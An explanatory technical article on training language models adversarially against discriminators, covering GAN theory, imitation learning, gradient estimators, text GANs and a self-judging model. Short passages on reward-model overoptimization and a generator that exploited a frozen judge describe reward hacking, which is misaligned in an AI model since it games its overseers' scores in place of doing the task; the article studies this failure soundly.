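# Training language models against a discriminator on their own samples, and the role of real data

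## The adversarial game between generator and discriminator

Adversarial training uses two models. The generator learns to produce samples, such as images or sentences, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real ones when given a mix of both. The generator earns a reward when its samples pass as real, and training alternates between updating the two models. For a language model, the real samples can be human text, expert answers to a set of questions, or text from a stronger "teacher" model. Some recent methods use one language model in both roles, which is a kind of self-play, or training in which a model's opponent is itself, in another role or as an earlier version.

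*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tested it on images. The first attempts at text, from 2017 on, used small models. Since 2025, several groups have returned to the idea with large language models, largely because a discriminator can supply a score that would otherwise have to come from human preference labels or an automatic check.

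### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole sequence is a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Generating text means drawing tokens from these factors in order. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model so that it gives a body of existing text as high a probability as possible, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with example answers to prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that SFT amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real distribution p and the model's distribution q,

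KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

which measures how far q is from p and equals zero only when the two coincide.

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B. Among the real samples, A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, and the model starts at 0.5 for each. Maximum likelihood training matches the model's probabilities to how often each output occurs in the real samples, so the model ends at 0.7 and 0.3.

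In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, samples its own answers, and a policy gradient update raises the probability of those that scored above average. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Elsewhere it usually comes from a reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI established the usual method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and collected human rankings of model outputs for 33,000. They then trained a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer, and ran reinforcement learning against its score on 31,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

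The reward model in this recipe only approximates human judgement, so optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used the score from one large reward model, which they called the gold reward, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the large model's comparisons, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The standard defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In their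 set-up, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

More labels increase the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. When labels are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent.

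Gao and colleagues extend their warning about frozen reward models to frozen discriminators. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They trained a model to write research abstracts and rewarded it whenever a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, mistook its abstract for the real one shown alongside. They told the judge in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward climbed steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When they retrained a discriminator alongside the generator, almost all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then recovered to about its starting level. The two runs also differed in the judge model and the form of the reward, so freezing the judge may not explain the whole difference.

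### The objective and its solution

Let D(z) be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a sample z is real. Goodfellow and colleagues measure the discriminator by the log-probability it gives to the correct labels:

V(G, D) = E_real[log D(z)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(z))]

E_real is an average over real samples, and E_gen is an average over generated ones. The discriminator's updates increase V and the generator's updates decrease it, so the problem is a minimax game, min_G max_D V.

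Hold the generator fixed for a moment. A single output z contributes

p_real(z) log D(z) + p_gen(z) log(1 − D(z))

to V, and if the discriminator is flexible enough, D(z) can take a separate value for every z. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_real(z)/D(z) = p_gen(z)/(1 − D(z)). Solving for D(z) gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(z) = p_real(z) / (p_real(z) + p_gen(z))

The expression is concave in D(z), so this is a maximum.

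In the two-output case, D*(A) = 0.7/1.2 = 0.583 and D*(B) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A scores higher because the generator produces it less often than it occurs in the real data. The average score is 0.479, so a policy gradient step raises the probability of A, which scores above the average, and lowers that of B.

| Generator's probability of A | D*(A) | D*(B) | Generator moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.375 | towards A |
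| 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.429 | towards A |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | nowhere |
| 0.9 | 0.438 | 0.750 | towards B |

At 0.7 the game is at equilibrium. Generated and real samples have the same distribution, so the best discriminator can only guess. The score of A decreases down the table, although A itself never changes, because D*/(1 − D*) = p_real/p_gen. The discriminator therefore gives higher scores to whatever the generator currently underproduces.

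Freezing the discriminator after the first round removes that correction. The discriminator would always score A at 0.583 and B at 0.375, so the generator would get the best average score by producing only A. It would never produce B, which makes up 30 per cent of the real samples. This is mode collapse, in which a generator covers only a narrow part of the variety in the real samples. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it results from training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

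Against an optimal discriminator, the generator's loss has a simple form. Let m(z) be the average of p_real(z) and p_gen(z). Then D*(z) = p_real(z)/2m(z) and 1 − D*(z) = p_gen(z)/2m(z), and each of the two logarithms in V gives up a −log 2:

V(G, D*) = −log 4 + KL(p_real‖m) + KL(p_gen‖m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_real‖p_gen)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is half the sum of those two KL terms. It is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. The loss therefore reaches its minimum, −log 4 or about −1.386, exactly when the generator reproduces the real distribution. The generator in the example starts with a loss of −1.344 and a divergence of 0.021. The divergence is small because the two distributions overlap so much that even the best discriminator, which calls every A real and every B generated, would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

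In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator step with one generator step. They also trained the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, so log(1 − D) is nearly flat and gives the generator little gradient. Maximising log D has the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients at this stage. Bou and colleagues use D itself as the reward, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

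### What the proof assumes

The convergence proof assumes that the generator and discriminator have unlimited capacity. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this condition as updating both players directly in function space, which for a language model would mean changing the probability of one output without affecting the others. In practice, training adjusts a neural network's weights, and a change that makes one output more likely also shifts the probabilities of many others.

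The discriminator must also reach its optimum before each generator step. With a weaker discriminator, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that lowering that bound guarantees nothing about the divergence. In the two-output case, a discriminator that answers 0.5 to everything gives V = −log 4, the equilibrium value, even though the generator still gives each output probability 0.5. Chance-level performance can therefore mean either that the samples match the real data or that the discriminator is poor.

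Finally, the proof assumes full distributions, but training uses finite samples. If ten real samples happen to contain eight A's, the game settles at a probability of 0.8 for A. The problem is far worse for long texts, because hardly any text occurs twice. A discriminator with enough capacity could memorise the real samples and score everything else near zero, which would leave the generator with very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues cite overfitting as a reason not to optimise the discriminator fully in each round, so the practical advice conflicts with the second assumption.

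Larger models have not closed these gaps. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, prove the same two results for a single language model that acts as both generator and discriminator, but they also assume infinite capacity. Text adds another difficulty because words are discrete, so the discriminator's gradient cannot flow back through them to the generator.

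A blunter objection is that language models don't need the game. GANs (generative adversarial networks) are attractive for images partly because they never have to compute the probability of a sample, but a language model computes that probability easily. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue that making samples hard to distinguish from real ones is therefore a roundabout way of maximising likelihood. For log-linear models, a family that includes a softmax layer over given features, they treat each feature as a discriminator. Each component of the gradient of the KL divergence then measures how well one feature distinguishes generated samples from real ones. When no feature can distinguish them, the model is already the maximum likelihood one. The two-output case is consistent with this, since counting reaches 0.7 in one step and the game takes many.

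The two criteria lead to different fits when the model is too simple to match the data. Their example fits human ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to m. Maximum likelihood has to pick m = 119, because any smaller value gives the oldest living person probability zero. About 17 per cent of sampled ages are then over 100, so anyone could tell the samples from real data.

Reasoning models weaken the objection in another way. They write out their working before they answer, but the reference data may contain only the answer. Computing the likelihood of that answer would then require summing over every possible working, which is infeasible. On four-digit multiplication, Bou and colleagues got 0.5 per cent accuracy from SFT on the bare answers and 94.9 per cent with the discriminator's score as the only reward. But SFT did better at deriving a molecule's formula from its text notation, at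 94.5 per cent against 81.6 per cent. The objection seems right for tasks that a model can learn just by copying the answer.

### From matching samples to imitating behaviour

Current language-model versions of the game descend from work on simulated control. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces them from GANs through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ho and Ermon (2016) developed GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* for policies that learn from recorded expert demonstrations, with no reward and no chance to ask the expert for more.

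Two approaches already existed. Behavioural cloning, the counterpart of SFT, fits the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small errors then carry the policy into situations outside the recordings, where it errs more. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal and trains a policy on it, which is expensive because a full round of reinforcement learning sits inside the loop. Ho and Ermon proved that this second route, taken to its end, gives a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure records how often each pair of situation s and action a comes up, with later steps counting for less. Matching distributions is what a GAN does, so they skipped the cost function and trained a discriminator on the pairs:

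min_π max_D E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here π is the policy, H(π) is its entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and λ is the weight on the entropy. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so their D is high for the learner. Each round runs the policy, updates the discriminator on the new pairs and the expert's pairs, and then takes a reinforcement learning step with the discriminator's output as the signal. The step limits how far the policy can move, because the signal is noisy.

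For language models, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the recordings are reference answers. Many methods simplify this by scoring only the finished answer.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On most of the harder physics simulations, it reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance at nearly every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many practice runs as training the expert from the true reward. The expert was itself a trained policy, so its recordings were probably more consistent than human writing is.

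### In what sense there is no reward model

The discriminator functions as a reward model, since it is a learned function whose score reinforcement learning maximises. Training a conventional reward model requires people to say which of two answers is better. The discriminator's labels require no human judgment, because the training program can automatically label each sample as reference data or newly generated text.

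The discriminator can be retrained constantly because its labels require no human work. *GLARE* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a language model that predicts how meetings continue. Each round trains the discriminator to rank a real continuation above several from the current model, and uses its scores as rewards. Ouyang and colleagues note that a reward model can also be retrained on new comparisons of the latest model's outputs, but each retraining needs more human labelling, and most of their comparisons came from models at the earlier, supervised stage.

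A reward model estimates what people prefer, whereas a discriminator estimates how likely a sample is to be real, given what the generator currently produces. A reward model can in principle rate a new answer above everything in its training data. At equilibrium, a discriminator gives every sample 0.5, so it retains no ranking of good and bad answers to reuse on another model. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) observes that GAIL, for the same reason, never recovers the expert's reward function and so does not fully count as inverse reinforcement learning.

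The real samples are the game's only standard of quality. If A is a common mistake and B is the correct answer, the generator still produces A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at equilibrium, and it would lose reward by giving the correct answer more often. The choice of real samples therefore sets the training target, as preference labels do in other methods, and mixing generated text into them shifts that target.

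## Passing the discriminator's verdict to a model that emits words

The generator in an image GAN turns random numbers into pixel values through a fixed calculation, and the discriminator's score varies smoothly with those pixels. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network affects its output, can therefore run from the score through the pixels into the generator's weights. Each update nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the score.

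A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token at random, and passes only that token to the discriminator. Suppose an update raises the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.51. Given the same random number, the draw nearly always produces the same token as before, and the discriminator's score doesn't change. About once in a hundred draws, a different token comes out and the score jumps. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation gives the model no useful gradient. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also points out that a gradient describes a slight change to the output, but the vocabulary probably contains no token that differs slightly from "cat" in the right direction.

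Gradients can't pass through the sampling of discrete words, but there are two ways to train the generator despite this. Policy gradient methods keep the sampling step and estimate the generator's gradient from the discriminator's scores alone, while continuous relaxations replace the step with a smooth approximation.

### Policy gradients

Write θ for the generator's weights and R(x) for the reward that the discriminator gives to a text x. The generator's average reward is Σ pθ(x) R(x). With the discriminator held fixed, only pθ(x) depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ R(x) ∇pθ(x). Substituting ∇pθ(x) = pθ(x) ∇log pθ(x) turns this sum into an average over the model's own samples:

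∇θ E_gen[R(x)] = E_gen[R(x) ∇θ log pθ(x)]

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient estimator, the generator produces a batch of texts, the discriminator scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its score. The update doesn't use the discriminator's derivative, so any program that outputs a number could replace the discriminator.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true gradient, but single estimates can be far off. In the earlier two-output example, the generator gives each output a probability of 0.5, and the optimal discriminator scores A at 0.583 and B at 0.375. If one weight sets the probability of A through a logistic function, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of +0.292 and a sample of B gives −0.188, while the true gradient is +0.052. Both estimates are several times too large in magnitude,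 and the estimate from B, which makes up half the samples on average, has the wrong sign. This happens because both scores are positive, so each update raises the probability of whichever output was sampled.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise without adding bias. With the average score of 0.479 as the baseline, A's reward is +0.104 and B's is −0.104, and both samples now give exactly +0.052. The noise never cancels this exactly in long texts, where one score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which words were responsible for it. Jang, Gu and Poole also note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the sample's dimension.

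### Continuous relaxations

Gumbel-softmax starts by rewriting the draw. Add an independent random number gᵢ, from a distribution called the Gumbel, to the log-probability of each token and pick the token with the largest total. This procedure picks every token with exactly its original probability. The randomness is now just another input, and only the step "pick the largest" still blocks the gradient. Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax:

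yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of token i, and τ is a temperature. The output y is a blend of tokens whose weights sum to one. If A and B are equally likely and A's random number is 0.6 higher than B's, the weight on A is 0.515 at τ = 10, 0.646 at τ = 1 and 0.998 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings the blend close to a real token but makes the gradients very noisy. The gradients are steadier at high temperatures, but they are biased because they are computed for a blend that the model will never emit. A "straight-through" version uses the real token in the forward pass and the blend's gradient in the backward pass.

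Jang and colleagues tested Gumbel-softmax on images of handwritten digits, using hidden variables with ten categories each. Its loss when predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half was 59.0, compared with 73.1 for REINFORCE.

Relaxations have had less success with text. In *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, Press, Bar and colleagues (2017) used a simpler one to generate 32 characters at a time, feeding the generator a weighted average of character representations at each step. Their discriminator received single characters for real text and blends for generated text, so it could distinguish the two by the blending alone. Perhaps for that reason, the generator quickly learned to put nearly all the weight on one character. The plain version still produced long runs of repeated symbols. It improved when they mixed sequence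 lengths, increased the maximum length gradually, and supplied real characters so that the generator had to add only the last one. Even then, only 3.8 per cent of its four-word sequences occurred in a held-out test set. In *MaskGAN*, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) remarked that efficient gradient approximations such as Gumbel-softmax had not yet shown strong results in text GANs. Most later work used policy gradients.

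### When every sample looks fake

Either method still needs scores that separate better samples from worse ones. Suppose the discriminator gives one generated text a probability D of 0.02 of being real and another 0.07. In the original objective, the generator minimizes log(1 − D), which is −0.020 for the first text and −0.073 for the second. These values are only about 0.05 apart, although the second probability is three and a half times the first. With log D, the alternative that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, the values are −3.91 and −2.66, a gap about 24 times as wide.

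The effect is just as large when the gradient flows through the discriminator. The discriminator computes a raw number and converts it to a probability, D. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw number has size D, or 0.02 for the worse text, whereas the derivative of log D has size 1 − D, or 0.98. A generator whose text is easily detected therefore learns almost nothing from the original objective.

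Log D has no lower limit, so a few very poor samples can dominate an update. A text with D = 0.0001, for example, gets a reward of −9.2. SeqGAN uses D itself as the reward, which is bounded but separates the two texts by only 0.05. Later methods often standardise the rewards within each batch, which restores the scale but also magnifies any error in the discriminator's scores.

Rescaling doesn't help if the discriminator rejects every sample with equal confidence. This happens easily with text, since one misplaced word can show that a sentence was generated. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues explain in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) that the generator gets no learning signal early in training if the discriminator judges only whole sentences. Most early text GANs avoided this problem by first training the generator with maximum likelihood, so that its samples were already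 plausible when adversarial training began.

### SeqGAN and MaskGAN

If maximum likelihood could already produce plausible text, adding adversarial training needed a justification, and the usual one was exposure bias, the text equivalent of compounding errors in behavioural cloning. During maximum likelihood training, the model continues only real prefixes, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. A GAN's generator continues its own output during training too.

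SeqGAN's discriminator scores only complete sequences, so Yu and colleagues estimated the value of each token with rollouts. After each token, the generator completed the sequence several times, and the average discriminator score of the completions became that token's reward. They first trained the generator with maximum likelihood and the discriminator on the generator's output, then trained the two in alternation.

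The SeqGAN paper ran a controlled test in which a small network with random weights, the "oracle", supplied the real data. The oracle produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens and could also compute the probability of any generated sequence. The average negative log-probability under the oracle was 9.038 for the likelihood-trained generator and 8.736 for SeqGAN, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.310. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether 60 poems had human authors. They attributed 54 per cent of SeqGAN's poems to humans, compared with 42 per cent of the likelihood model's and 60 per cent of the real ones.

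Training was sensitive to how often each model was updated. With many generator updates for each discriminator update, the scores improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and gradually became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator got several rounds of training after each generator update.

In MaskGAN, Fedus and colleagues gave the generator the easier task of filling in stretches blanked out of a real text. The discriminator scores each token separately, so the generator can learn which word was wrong. The discriminator also needs information about which words came from the original text. Given only "the director director guided the series", it couldn't determine which "director" had been filled in and gave both the same probability. An extra output on the discriminator predicted the remaining reward, and using this prediction as a baseline cut the variance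 of the gradient estimates by a factor of about ten.

Raters compared 40-word film reviews written from scratch by MaskGAN and by the same model trained with maximum likelihood. They preferred MaskGAN's text in 44 per cent of comparisons and the maximum-likelihood model's in 18 per cent. The gap was smaller for 20-word news extracts, at 35 per cent to 26 per cent.

The gain in quality came with a loss of variety. In MaskGAN's samples, 88.2 per cent of four-word sequences were unique, against 91.9 per cent for the plain language model. Its perplexity on real text also rose during adversarial training, eventually reaching 400, which means that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 400 equally likely words. Fedus and colleagues suspected that MaskGAN was failing to reproduce some of the variety in real text, mainly towards the ends of sequences. Raters who compare two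 extracts at a time would hardly notice this. The oracle score in the SeqGAN test can't detect it, because a generator that repeats one highly probable sequence gets an excellent score.

### The temperature comparison

Lowering the sampling temperature also trades variety for quality, and it takes much less compute because it requires no further training. Language models normally sample through a softmax, and dividing its inputs by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16.

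In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues tested whether text GANs achieved anything beyond this. They built a GAN on the SeqGAN design and added improvements from later papers, each of which they could switch on or off. For each dataset, they tried 300 configurations of the GAN but only 50 of a likelihood-trained model, which used the same code without the adversarial part. They sampled from every model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which gave each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is better whatever balance of quality and variety a user wants.

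On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, the likelihood model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 6.91 for the best GAN listed. Its score improved to 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, but at 0.001 it produced the same sequence over and over, which shows that a quality score means little without a measure of variety.

The quality measure for news text is BLEU-5, which checks how many of a sample's word sequences, up to five words long, also occur in real text. Self-BLEU-5 makes the same check against the model's other samples, so a high value means the model repeats itself. LeakGAN, in the table below, is a successor of SeqGAN whose discriminator also passes internal information to the generator.

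| Source of text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN repeats itself less than the likelihood model does at this temperature, but its quality is far lower, so these two rows alone don't show which model is better. The full curves show that the likelihood model outperformed every reinforcement-learning GAN at every balance of quality and variety. It also beat the leading GAN that used a smooth objective instead of reinforcement learning. Only one method, cooperative training, matched it, and it did so on the oracle data with an objective close to likelihood.

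Caccia and colleagues found that the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial updates began. Much of the apparent gain in quality was therefore probably the kind that lowering the temperature gives without adversarial training. Their best GANs also had the smallest learning rates and long pretraining, so they had moved least from the likelihood solution. Exposure bias seemed less damaging than the difficulty of adversarial training.

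The metrics are open to criticism. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed that a simple model of five-word sequences nearly matches real text on BLEU-5, although its sentences are very poor. They also suspected that scores computed by a language model favour models trained as language models. But the likelihood model did best on both kinds of metric, so the result looks reliable for small recurrent networks writing short texts without a prompt.

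### Attempts to repair the game

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues then removed the likelihood pretraining. The discriminator in their model, ScratchGAN, reads a sentence from left to right and gives each token a reward of 2D − 1, where D is the probability that the token comes from real text, given the words before it, so the generator gets feedback on each word without rollouts. Very large batches reduced gradient noise and helped more than any other change. Regularisation kept the discriminator from memorising the training text. None of 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

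ScratchGAN did slightly better than the likelihood model on a metric that compares generated and real sentences by their overall meaning, but worse on local grammar. Its perplexity on real news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood model, so on average it gave each real word about a quarter as much probability. "Training Language GANs from Scratch" notes that this comparison favours the likelihood model, which is trained to minimise perplexity, but a gap this wide suggests that ScratchGAN missed much of what real text contains.

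A year later, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, traced part of the instability to the way the generator samples. They took a generator that summarises news articles and trained separate discriminators on its output at different temperatures. Each then estimated how likely various texts were to be human:

| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Greedy output (temperature 0) | Ordinary samples (temperature 1) |
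|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| A mix of temperatures | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained on ordinary samples rated the generator's greedy output, produced by taking the most likely token at every step, almost as highly as human writing. Ordinary sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, and Scialom and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of this happening at least once in 20 steps is above 99.96 per cent. A discriminator can probably spot such samples by their stray words without learning much else, which makes its scores unreliable for the model's most probable outputs. Those outputs are close to what users see, because practical systems usually search for high-probability text.

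Their remedy is to sample at a low temperature, such as 0.2, and train both models on these samples. To keep the policy gradient unbiased for the original generator, they weight each sample by its ordinary probability divided by its probability at the low temperature. If A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3, sampling at 0.2 produces A about 98.6 per cent of the time, so each A gets a weight of about 0.71 and each B about 21. Weights as large as B's would make training unstable, so they cap the weights at 5 and add a correction term based on ordinary samples.

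On news summaries, a likelihood-trained model with 60 million parameters scored 40.37 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summary. Adversarial training with ordinary sampling lowered the score to 36.42, while adversarial training with cold sampling raised it to 40.74. Cold sampling therefore mostly prevented a loss of four points, and its gain over likelihood training alone was under half a point. For news text generated without a prompt, the best cold-sampling versions outperformed the likelihood model across the whole temperature curve, which no earlier text GAN had done. Human judges rated the fluency of a larger model's questions about a passage at 4.36 out of 5 after adversarial training, up from 3.80, but found the questions slightly less answerable.

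*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) replaces the real-or-fake discriminator with a critic that compares two texts and classifies the first as better, worse or indistinguishable. In the critic's training pairs, a real text counts as better than a generated one, and two texts from the same source usually count as indistinguishable. To help the critic distinguish good generated text from bad, the training data also pairs samples from late in pretraining with samples from early in pretraining. The generator receives a positive reward when the critic classifies its new sample as better than one of its own earlier samples, a negative reward when the new sample is worse, and no reward when the two are indistinguishable.

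One caption from early in training read "a man holding a suitcase holding a phones." SeqGAN's discriminator gave it a reward of 0.018, and the critic gave it 0.051 when comparing it with a real caption. The critic gave it 0.561 when comparing it with an earlier caption from the same generator, so even a weak generator can get a useful signal about which of its bad sentences are better. Late in training, SeqGAN's discriminator gave "A woman sitting on a bench on a park" 0.825, but the sentence scored only 0.086 against the generator's other captions, which by then were about as good. The lower score reduces the incentive to keep repeating a successful sentence.

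On image captions, human ratings rose from 2.96 out of 5 with likelihood training to 3.84 with self-play. The captions' perplexity under a separate language model fell from 338 to 231. Using real captions as the opponents instead of earlier samples gave a perplexity of 277, and removing the pairwise critic gave 342, so pairwise comparison accounted for more of the gain than self-play did. The captions were more varied than those from earlier GANs but less varied than those from likelihood training. The main caption results give one score per model instead of scores across a range of sampling temperatures, so they don't show whether a likelihood model sampled at a lower temperature would have done as well. Although the generator competes only with itself, the critic still learns to judge quality largely from real text.

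### Turning a distinguisher into a likelihood gain

A short calculation suggests why likelihood training was so hard to beat. Set the reward in the REINFORCE formula to p_real(x)/p_gen(x). The generator's own probabilities cancel, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues show, following earlier work:

E_gen[(p_real(x)/p_gen(x)) ∇log p_gen(x)] = E_real[∇log p_gen(x)]

The right-hand side is the gradient that maximum likelihood training follows. An optimal discriminator D* supplies the reward p_real/p_gen, because this ratio equals D*/(1 − D*). Even so, training on that reward gives only a noisy estimate of a gradient that likelihood training can compute directly from the real text.

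Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers imperfect discriminators. Let f(x), between 0 and 1, say how fake a text looks. Its advantage a is the average of f over generated texts minus its average over real ones. On an even mix of the two, a distinguisher with advantage a is right with probability ½ + a/2. Now make suspicious texts less likely:

q′(x) = q(x) · exp(−a f(x)) / Z

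Here q is the current model, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The average log-probability of the real texts changes by −a · E_real[f] − log Z. To bound log Z, use log Z ≤ Z − 1 together with exp(−r) ≤ 1 − r + r²/2 for r ≥ 0. This gives

log Z ≤ −a · E_gen[f] + a²/2

The log-loss therefore falls by at least a · (E_gen[f] − E_real[f]) − a²/2, which equals a²/2 because a is defined as E_gen[f] − E_real[f].

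In the two-output case, let f be 1 for B and 0 for A. The generator produces B 50 per cent of the time, and B makes up 30 per cent of the real samples, so the advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The formula raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.55. This reduces the log-loss from 0.693 to 0.658, a drop of 0.035, which is more than the 0.02 the proof guarantees.

The converse also holds. Suppose another model fits the real text better, and the two models' probabilities for any text differ by at most a fixed factor. Then the ratio of those probabilities yields a function that distinguishes the current model's samples from real text. As long as distinguishers and models have similar power, a model's samples are easy to detect in nearly the same cases where its likelihood can be improved.

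For whole texts, computing the normalizing constant Z would mean summing over every possible sequence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this with a next-token game. The distinguisher sees a real prefix followed by either the real next token or one drawn from the model, so Z sums only over the vocabulary. For sequences of N tokens, correcting the model with a distinguisher of advantage b lowers the log-loss by at least N·b²/2. Because the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of corrections can have an advantage above a given threshold. With 20-token sequences and a starting loss of 100, no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1 after at most 1,000 rounds.

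Each correction adds the distinguisher's output to the model as another feature, so the model grows. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that one might as well train a larger model from the start, but that doesn't help if the model has to stay small. A model of fixed size may be unable to represent the correction, and then the two goals can diverge, as they did when a uniform distribution had to fit human ages. The guarantee also covers only the training text. A distinguisher that has memorised this text has a large advantage, and building it into the model makes the model memorise the text too.

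The next-token game also uses only real prefixes. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would write perfect text, but small errors after real prefixes can grow once the model continues its own output. Scialom and colleagues tested for this effect by training one discriminator on summaries the model wrote freely and another on human prefixes to which the model added a single token. The first discriminator was more accurate, and the gap grew with length, as exposure bias would predict. But the second was also fairly accurate, so much of what distinguishes generated text from human text is already present in single next-token choices, where likelihood training can correct it.

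The argument against adversarial training also assumes that the likelihood of the real text is easy to compute. That assumption fails when a model uses hidden reasoning, so the argument is much weaker for reasoning models than for the text GANs of 2016 to 2020.

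## One model as both generator and real-or-fake judge

Early text GANs used a separate network as the discriminator. A current chat model can already be prompted to judge whether a person wrote a text, so the same weights can both generate samples and judge them. Wu and colleagues built SGALM (Self-Generative Adversarial LLM) on this idea. It needs a pre-trained model and a set of real samples, but no reward model, verifier or second network.

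### One round of training

The main test uses GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the set, reports that people wrote both the problems and the worked solutions, so the real samples are human text. Solutions repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, as in `<<24+36=60>>`, and give the final answer after four hash marks. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) treats the bracket notation as jargon that a general-purpose model wouldn't use by default.

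A round begins when the program picks four training examples at random, puts them in the prompt and asks the model to follow the pattern and provide a new one. The model then writes a new question and its worked answer. The outputs vary because tokens are sampled randomly and the examples change, with about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to pick four GSM8K problems in order. The model writes as many new problems as the training set contains.

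The same weights then act as the discriminator. A different prompt shows the model one sample, real or generated, and asks for a single word: "Real" for human-written text or "Fake" for text from a language model. The program reads the probabilities of the two words instead of sampling one of them:

D(z) = p(Real | z) / ( p(Real | z) + p(Fake | z) )

If "Real" has probability 0.60 and "Fake" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, D is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This ratio changes smoothly with the model's weights, so backpropagation can optimize it directly. The model needs no extra output layer.

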